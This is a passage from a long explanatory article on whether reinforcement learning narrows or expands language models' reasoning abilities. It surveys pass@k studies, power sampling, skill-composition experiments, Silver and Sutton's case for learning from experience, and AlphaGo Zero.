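On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led the base model by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL 30%. ProRL's score barely rose with a thousand times as many attempts, so it must have answered some questions correctly nearly every time and the rest almost never. On three other tasks, including a graph-colouring task with 20 points, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2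 gained, 39 were outside mathematics.

Wu and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained only 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On two other benchmarks, it was ahead of its starting point partway through training but behind it by the end. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed these temporary gains.

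### Learning from written solutions

If the limit comes from the model's own rollouts, training on solutions from elsewhere should help it past that limit. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning one trained on R1's written reasoning. The distilled model clearly beat the base model at every number of samples, including the large numbers at which the reinforcement-learned model lost its lead. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

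In a better controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same 103,000 mathematics problems, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by DAPO. On Minerva, with 256 samples per question, the fine-tuned model solved 28 questions that the base model had not and failed 18 that the base model had solved. The DAPO model gained 12 and lost 34. With one attempt per question, however, the DAPO model scored higher, at 41% to 36%. Across six benchmarks, fine-tuning never reduced the total number of questions solved, while DAPO reduced it on four.

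The two methods still did not give the model the same information. Fine-tuning trains it to copy whole worked solutions, including steps it would rarely have tried, whereas DAPO only marks what the model writes. So the results show that a small model can learn more than it does from its own rollouts. They don't show that reinforcement learning can never produce new methods, because R1, the teacher in Yue's comparison, was trained partly by reinforcement learning. Some of what the student learned may have come from that training, or all of it may have been present in R1's much larger base model.

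ProRL further complicates the question because it started from a small model already distilled from R1. The "base model" that solved so many problems with thousands of samples had therefore already learned from the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Better answers without any training

If reinforcement learning only redistributes probability, a clever way of sampling from the base model should do much the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. It aims to draw each complete output y with probability

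q(y) = p(y)^α / (sum of p(y′)^α over all outputs y′),

where p is the base model's probability and α is a number above 1. They mostly used α = 4. Raising probabilities to a power makes likely outputs likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

Lowering the temperature resembles sharpening but works one token at a time. For example, a model might have only three possible outputs: one that begins with token A and has a probability of 40%, and two that begin with token B and have probabilities of 30% each.

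| Output | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then its only ending | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| B, then one ending | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| B, then the other ending | 30% | 42% | 19% |

At low temperature the model picks the opening without regard to how it continues. B has a probability of 60% and A has 40%. Since 0.6⁴ is about five times 0.4⁴, the model picks B about five times as often as A. Power sampling compares whole outputs instead. The output that begins with A has a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, and each output that begins with B has a weight of 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so A becomes the more likely opening. In a mathematics problem, A might be an opening that leads to one clear solution, while B leads to several less certain ones.

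Summing over all possible outputs is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a block of tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, strongly favoring the one that is more likely under the base model. It repeats this process ten times per block and never uses a verifier.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone produced a gain two-thirds as large as GRPO's. On the programming test HumanEval, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, but the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Power sampling also kept the base model's success rate at large k, but it needed nearly nine times as many tokens per answer.

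The explanation of these gains has since changed. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers don't come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. A later version of the method develops 64 drafts in parallel, but the final drafts had only six distinct beginnings among them. A simpler procedure that regularly copies the most likely drafts and drops the rest gave most of the improvement. Training a model to match the power distribution closely produced noisy gains that depended on the model and the task.

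This undermines the theory behind power sampling more than the case for sharpening, because even cruder ways of favouring likely outputs seem to work. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that the power distribution is also the ideal result of a kind of reinforcement learning that uses the base model's own log-probability as the reward. This training uses no outside information about which answers are right. In cases where it would do about as well as RLVR, the verifier adds little to what the base model already rated as likely.

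On harder problems, however, power sampling brought no consistent improvement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 120 AIME problems, on which GRPO had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The sampler may be part of the reason, since the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. But these results don't support the simplest version of the sharpening claim, that reinforcement learning just favours outputs that were already likely under the base model.

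Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens, or some 250 in an average answer, and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just forcing the answer to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. At the later points of disagreement, inserting the base model's own most likely token instead of the trained model's gave only a small part of the remaining gain.

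The base model could therefore carry out nearly all the steps of a good solution, as the sharpening account predicts, but it could not reliably choose between steps. Whether choosing better counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but it is a large part of what makes a good mathematician. The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so a model can get most of the accuracy gain without narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

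### Where the alternatives disappear

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in a solution where variety disappears. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for instance, one can write 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew exactly what share of them a model found. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and drew 320 samples per puzzle:

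| Stage | Puzzles solved, k = 1 | Puzzles solved, k = 256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The 67% fall in the share of solutions found, which Zhou and Li emphasise, is measured from step 50. The final model found slightly more solutions than the base model and solved many more puzzles within 256 attempts. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format, so early training probably widened the range of solutions it found mostly by teaching it to format answers correctly. After step 50, training narrowed that range again, and by step 275 the model solved none of the puzzles it had missed at step 50.

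Most of the narrowing happened in the part of a solution before the first calculation. Between step 25 and step 275, the average log-probability per token of known correct solutions fell by 4.50 before the first arithmetic operator and by 0.28 after it. Giving the final model an opening such as "4 ×" to continue raised its rate of valid solutions with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. For 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275, the step-275 model reached a valid solution 52.9% of the time when given the opening, slightly more often than at step 50.

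So the model could still complete these solutions but no longer started them. This probably happened because openings that did badly early in training became less common, which gave the model fewer chances to earn a reward for them. Kim and No's experiment with rare first tokens had also shown that a model can complete solutions it rarely begins.

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's range of methods without reducing the share of problems it can solve. The narrower range is a handicap mainly when the favoured method fails. In one school problem, a baker ends up with 110 cookies and the solver must work out how many he baked the year before. Before reinforcement learning, 10 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 59 correct answers worked backwards from the 110. Afterwards, none of its 64 answers did and most set up an equation, but the problem remained easy for the model. Across six mathematics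 benchmarks, the variety of the model's first calculations fell by 30%, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts stayed at about 75%.

The amount of narrowing also depends on the training that comes before reinforcement learning. Zhou and Li tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, which had already been trained on worked examples and on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt accuracy from 50.8% to 61.3% and its success rate within 64 attempts from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the variety of its first calculations fell only modestly.

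### Error signals inside the model

The sharpening claim is also about what changes inside a network. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model saved during its reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions to school math problems, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.798 and 0.840 on the added-3 error across the 13 versions, with no clear trend.

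The method could detect changes. A probe for distinguishing early versions of the model from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer token but close to chance during the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changes the model's output but not its internal representation of errors. This finding is narrow, because single-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, which left little improvement for internal changes to explain. A model could also learn a new way to solve problems without getting better at detecting a planted error.

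Their sampling results fit the conclusion less well. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they say proves that the knowledge was already there. The 94.5% supports this, since it shows that nearly all the problems were within reach early on. But problems that come within reach only after further training are, if anything, evidence of expansion. The rise could appear because the model learned something new, though sharpening could also produce it. For example, if sharpening raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%.

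The numbers are too small to decide between these readings. This part of the study used 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three problems. Also, the earliest version had already gone through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the study has no measurement of the model before that training began.

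## The claim that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities

Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from school and competition mathematics, which is common in base models' training text. If a base model solves 95% of a benchmark within 256 attempts, reinforcement learning can raise that figure by at most five points, however much the model learns. Researchers who think reinforcement learning can teach new abilities therefore look for problems on which the base model fails completely. Many invent their own tasks so that they know what the model could have learned from its training text.

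### An invented puzzle language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind called DELTA. One part adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours, written as letters, so BRRR means blue followed by three reds. A "puller" removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a route that depends on that colour. A "painter" adds a colour to the end. The team invented a text format for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so no training text should have contained the solutions.

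The main experiment used a single family of puzzles, in which the factory must accept a tape if a given run of colours, such as BRRR, appears anywhere on it. It used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has 4 billion parameters and solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

Training with GRPO and a pass/fail reward stalled, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout fails. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, which distinguishes better failures from worse ones. This also stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. What worked was using the two rewards in sequence, with a warm-up on partial credit followed by pass/fail. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply,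 and the final model solved all the test puzzles. The team calls this jump "grokking", a term for sudden success after a long period of training with little visible progress.

The model probably wrote some correct programs during the 450 flat steps. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350 correct programs over that period.

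The team printed one answer to the BRRR puzzle from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Both describe a machine that tracks how much of the pattern it has matched. The first machine rejects the robot at the first wrong colour, so it fails on RBRRR, which contains BRRR starting at the second letter. The trained model's machine returns to an earlier state and keeps reading. This is a standard way of searching text, and the model's first answer already mentioned finite state machines, so the general idea probably came from its training data. The model did not invent an algorithm, but it learned to make the idea work in an unfamiliar language, a useful ability it had shown no sign of having.

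### What zero successes can prove

A model that solves nothing in 128 attempts may still have a small chance, p, of succeeding on any one of them. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

If a model fails all 128 attempts at one puzzle, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 2.3%. A model with that success rate would fail all 128 attempts about 5% of the time.

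The DELTA result is stronger than that because the model failed all 12,800 attempts across 100 puzzles. Its average success rate is therefore below about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. This limit applies only to the average, so one puzzle could have a rate of 2.3% if the other 99 had rates close to zero.

| Test with no successes | Attempts | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One puzzle | 128 | 2.3% |
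| 100 puzzles, 128 attempts each | 12,800 | 0.023% (average) |
| One puzzle, at Wu and colleagues' largest budget | 16,384 | 0.018% |

So DELTA doesn't prove that the base model couldn't write these programs. If its success rate was 0.02% on every puzzle, it would have solved about 96% of them within the 16,384 attempts Wu and colleagues allowed in their largest tests. A sceptic could then have called the same training run sharpening. The failure of plain pass/fail training suggests that the true rate was lower, since a rate of 0.02% would have produced a correct program about every six or seven steps. But isolated successes might not have been enough to start learning.

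The result does prove expansion in the practical sense. Training raised the average success rate from below 0.023% to nearly 100%, a factor of more than 4,000, and made every test puzzle solvable. Someone limited to 128 attempts per puzzle can now solve puzzles that they couldn't solve with the base model. Whether the base model would have succeeded after a million attempts matters for theories of what training does, but makes little practical difference to that user.

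### Problems that need a different kind of solution

The same method failed on a slightly harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, in which the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape. Painters can only add colours at the end, so the factory has to add the new colours there, move the original colours behind them and stop at the right point. Partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

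DELTA also includes a programming task in which the model writes code to predict where objects will be after bouncing inside polygons. Sun and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as a rotating container or gravity. The model could already solve some of these, so they used a pass/fail reward throughout. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200.

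They then tested three kinds of new problem, loosely based on Boden's three forms of creativity. On harder versions of the same problems, the model solved 50–75% at the next level of difficulty but less than 10% at the "hard" level. On problems that combined two complications, such as a moving container with gravity, it solved 60–70%, compared with almost none before training. On problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly, it still solved almost none.

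Reinforcement learning worked less well on combined problems in *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers. It often brought a model above 69% on each of two mathematical skills, but the model usually failed when a problem required both. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can often just merge two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical solution may need a new idea to connect its parts. On both benchmarks, reinforcement learning produced almost no improvement on problems that need a new strategy.

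### Learning to combine skills

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills comes from *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One doubles every letter and another removes adjacent repeats. Doubling the letters in "abc" gives "aabbcc", and removing the repeats then returns "abc". In the opposite order, the final result is "aabbcc". A model has to know what each function does and apply them in the right order.

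Training had two stages. First, the team gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions' code and had it work out their effects on sample strings. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, so that it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, they trained the model on nested pairs of functions, using reinforcement learning with only a right-or-wrong reward. The tests used only functions that the team had set aside, so the model had never practised combining them.

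Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90% but left it near zero on nests of three or more functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on nests of three and from 1% to about 15% on nests of four, although the model had never trained on anything deeper than two. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate only its own correct answers, used the same pairs but improved accuracy on nests of three by less than one percentage point.

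On the harder problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model also grew with more attempts. On problems with five nested functions, it led by 4 points after one attempt and by about 25 points after roughly a thousand. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank, as it had in Yue and colleagues' tests. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide new skills, because the starting model catches up on the easy ones.

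The model's mistakes are the clearest evidence of what it learned. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of its answers to nests of three ignored the nesting completely, and over a third misunderstood it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and 55% of its answers handled the structure correctly but got an individual function wrong. However, reinforcement learning could have partly restored an old skill instead of creating a new one. Llama had almost certainly seen a lot of code with nested functions before the experiment. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples with only one function each, which may have taught it to ignore nesting.

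The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li used. The team first fine-tuned a model on the basic skills for both tasks. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions then raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles from about 17% to 35%, while training on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely, however well it could combine string functions. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained a model on Countdown itself and found that it could solve larger puzzles and use arrangements of operations that it hadn't practised, though it remained weak on some lopsided arrangements.

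### The component skills have to come first

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies this condition using invented biographies. In one example, a company has a new chief editor, and the question asks for the occupation of that editor's business partner. The prompt identifies the editor, but the model has to remember who the partner is and what the partner does from training. It therefore has to combine two skills, reading new facts from a prompt and recalling old ones.

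The team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model either on the two skills separately or on combined questions, then tested it on combined questions. A "path" here is a sequence of relations, such as chief editor, then business partner, then occupation.

| Fine-tuned on | Familiar paths | New paths, familiar relations | Paths with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
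| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The model trained on combined questions got excellent results on familiar material, but when a question involved a relation it had never practised, it did even worse than the model that had learned the skills separately. After reinforcement learning on combined questions, the model that had learned the skills separately improved a great deal and ended up clearly better than the other model on new relations. The other model improved very little. It had little room to improve on familiar paths, but that doesn't explain its failure on new relations. Models that started with only one of the two skills didn't generalise well either.

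A model that has the component skills doesn't always learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve individual algebra problems and was then trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. It improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two, but not at all if it hadn't. The paper acknowledges a tension with Yuan's result.

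The two results are probably compatible. Yuan's model trained on pairs, and even a model that had practised only single functions solved some pairs, so there were correct answers to reward. Chains of three to five functions give a model many more chances to go wrong, and one that has never seen a chain may not produce any correct answers. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports the same distinction. Models that reliably performed every component skill could still fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution, and a modest amount of fine-tuning on combined problems was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. So a model needs the component skills and must at least occasionally combine them correctly.

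Some evidence comes from ordinary mathematics too. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became a quantity in the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are average accuracies on single attempts, so they don't show whether the models could already have solved the longer chains with many attempts. But they make it less likely that training on combinations helps only with string puzzles.

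### Gains that the average conceals

If reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, ordinary training on mathematics should also show some sign of it. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems. They tested it on 976 other problems, with 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 711 of these at least once and never solved the other 265.

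| Correct answers in 256 attempts | Newly solved after 2 passes | Newly solved after 20 passes | Lost after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

For lost problems, the number of correct answers refers to the base model. Most of the gains came early and the losses built up later, much as in the run that Wu and colleagues followed.

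Some of these changes are luck. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of producing no correct answers in 256 attempts, and would look newly solved the next time the model succeeded. Chen and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would produce this pattern. If a model's success rate doesn't change and it gets c correct answers across two rounds of 256 attempts, the chance that all of them fall in the second round is 50% for c = 1 and about 3% for c = 5. By this standard, most of the 70 newly solved problems are weak evidence, and only three are individually unlikely to be luck.

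The team also points out that 68 of the 265 problems counted as solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints. This is less convincing than it seems, because a model with a constant 0.5% success rate on a problem would produce a correct answer at both of two checkpoints about half the time. The evidence for losses is much clearer, since luck alone would have produced about as many gains as losses, but after 20 passes there were four times as many losses as gains.

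Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. Their system drew eight rollouts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the best simple estimate of the success rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate is virtually certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but the model can already solve it. Each update may also reduce the variety of the model's outputs and leave it unable to solve other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average single-attempt accuracy on two of the harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

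They tested this explanation by updating the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. On two difficult benchmarks, the trained model solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower that share, and the drop grew with the number of successes. This test is better evidence than the list of newly solved problems because it compares whole benchmarks and changes only which problems the model trains on.

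It is less clear that the model learned anything new. When all eight rollouts fail, there is no correct answer to reward. GRPO would make no update from such a group, but this experiment gave each failure a reward of −1, so training could only make those wrong answers less likely and leave more probability for everything else. If that is enough for the model to start finding correct solutions, it was probably already close to producing them. Many of the problems were also easier than eight failures suggest, since a model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will still fail eight times in a row 66% of the time.

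The team then developed a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. It raised accuracy with one attempt per problem from 28.5% to 37.1% on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad problems. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 78.5%, the same as the base model, whereas ordinary training lowered the figure. On the 2025 AIME, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems. All these results come from single training runs of one model. They suggest that developers can avoid much of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, but they provide only slight evidence of expansion on ordinary mathematics problems.

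### Whether the experimenters supplied the answer

A sceptic can object that the clearest successes depended on help. DELTA gave the model partial credit until it was close enough to succeed by itself. Yuan and Cheng chose the component skills, taught them, and then set problems that required exactly those skills. On this view, the researchers had already found the path to the solution, and the model only had to follow it.

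The objection is weaker for partial credit than for component skills. The share of tests a program passes contains no information about how to pass the others. It is calculated from the same test cases as the pass/fail verdict, but it reflects more of their results. Many real problems also have a graded measure of success, such as a program's running time. A proof checker's verdict on a complete proof, however, is usually only yes or no.

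Choosing the right preparation can require knowing a lot about the solution. In another DELTA experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the partial-credit warm-up with training on easier puzzles. After training on puzzles about matching patterns of colours, the model learned to solve nearly all of the target puzzles, which involved finding a run of colours. Training on puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers didn't help, although they were about as difficult. Someone who understands the target puzzle can see why, but a mathematician working on an open problem may not know which easier problems are relevant.

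Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) best answer the objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, because their model received no partial credit and was not taught the strategies it developed. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language with rules for replacing short strings with single letters. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a". The training data showed only one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then gave the model a long string and rewarded it for reaching the correct final letter in the right format, even if the steps in between were invalid.

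On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time made the full solution longer than the 256-token limit. At the two hardest levels, before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. By the calculation used for DELTA, that puts its average success rate below about 0.009%. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

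It did this by merging steps. Using the two rules above, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a", and the trained model learned to go straight from "bae" to "a". The researchers had generated all the training data, so they knew it contained no merged steps and could check whether each merged step the model used was valid. The model mostly applied single rules at first, but after about 12,500 rounds of training it used merged steps more often than single rules, and it reused the same merged steps on new problems. Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many of them were invalid. That method trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including any bad steps, while GRPO also penalises steps that are common in failed answers to the same problem.

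Two details limit what this shows. The earlier model failed on the hardest problems partly because of the length limit, and might have solved some of them if allowed to write more. Also, 60% of the problems used in reinforcement learning were short enough to solve one rule at a time, so the model could earn rewards and improve on those before it needed any shortcuts. These easier problems gave it a way to learn to merge steps without being shown how.

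The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, when simplifying logical circuits. After GRPO, the model found within 16 attempts valid shortened solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. It could also use its new shortcuts with different variables and on one type of problem that training had never required it to solve. The objection about hints therefore doesn't rule out new abilities, but it does correctly identify that in all the successful experiments, the model could earn some reward early on, from partial credit or from easier problems that used related skills.

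## The claim that learning from experience escapes human data

People designed the tasks in the experiments that taught models new abilities. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want people to play a much smaller part. Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook and shared the 2024 Turing Award. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data limits what current models can achieve, and that learning from interaction with an environment removes the limit.

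### The argument for experience

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks, but think it probably can't make one superhuman across many important fields. They say that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Undiscovered theorems and technologies aren't in any text. A program that learns by acting produces its own data, and the data gets better as the program does, just as a stronger chess player's games contain better moves to learn from.

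They also object to training on people's ratings. Raters judge advice before anyone has followed it, so the model can't discover a strategy that raters underestimate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. A health assistant's reward might combine a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and the reward for a program that designs materials might come from a simulated strength test. They want such systems to learn continuously over months or years, and to reason in something other than human language if that works better.

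One argument draws on history. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing hypotheses against the world. Silver and Sutton conclude that a system that doesn't do this becomes an echo chamber of existing knowledge.

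This is a good argument that a learner needs outside feedback. But the learner only gets feedback on what it tries. A program that attributes lightning to spirits could experiment with different prayers for years and never test for electric charge. Experience can replace the human judge, but the learner still has to come up with the ideas, and a language model's ideas come at first from human text.

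The essay is also less critical of language models than its title suggests. It presents both DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof as successes for self-generated data. AlphaProof, a theorem prover, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. RLVR is therefore already a limited form of learning from experience, though it is still unclear how far it can move a model from its starting point.

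Sutton was harsher in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world. This criticism fits base models better than models trained by RLVR, which are rewarded for correct answers. He has cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. The Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, success in a simulated game is weak evidence about learning in the real world.

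Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. He compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-teaching systems to a renewable source (Folha de Pernambuco, *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*). By April the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product (Exame, *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA*, 2026). It added six "cofounders" in September, and according to Kahn (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), it plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Those programs are still the best evidence for Silver's view.

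### AlphaGo and move 37

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. The move was later seen as decisive and original, and it is now the standard example of a machine finding something that people had missed.

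AlphaGo began with human data. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network that learned to predict the next move from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It predicted 57% of moves correctly. A copy of this network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team used games played by the improved copy to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, using the network trained on human games to suggest moves and the value network to help judge the resulting positions.

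DeepMind reported that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The search could still consider it because of how it divides its attention. At each step it examines the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations run from the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 5 and P is 0.0001. If the search hasn't tried the move, the second term is only 0.005 after 100 simulations, but it reaches 0.5 after a million, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A long enough search therefore tries even very unlikely moves. If the positions that follow look good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to the move.

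So a network that imitated people was unlikely to play move 37, but sampling from it could feasibly produce the move. If the network gave the move a probability of one in 10,000, then 10,000 samples would include it at least once 63% of the time. Imitation alone would not have led AlphaGo to prefer move 37 to more common moves. It did so because of its search and its value network, which had learned from self-play.

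The same paper contains an early example of the narrowing that later appeared in language models. AlphaGo's search worked better with move suggestions from the network trained on human games than with those from the stronger self-play version. The team's explanation was that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### AlphaGo Zero

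AlphaGo Zero removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, gave it the rules and a single network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. Training repeated this cycle:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, and the number of times the search tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
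2. The program chooses a move using π and plays on until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. Training moves p towards π and v towards z by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.
4. The new network takes over self-play if it wins at least 55% of its games against the current one.

At first the network's predictions are worthless, and the games are close to random. But each game has a winner, so the network can start learning which positions tend to win. Better predictions improve the search, and the search then gives the network better moves to copy. The program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so the search has some chance of trying any legal move.

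After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which was much stronger than the version that played Lee. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that people play in the corners, and later preferred some variations that professionals hadn't known.

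This shows that reinforcement learning can discover good strategies without human examples, at least in Go. Training on human games even seems to have held the earlier programs back.

### What carries over to text

In slides for a conference talk, Yue and colleagues put the number of possibilities at about 10⁷⁶⁸ for Go and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for text. The first figure is roughly the number of orders in which stones could fill the board's 361 points, and the second is the number of 2,000-token texts possible with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But size can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games were also a negligible fraction of 10⁷⁶⁸.

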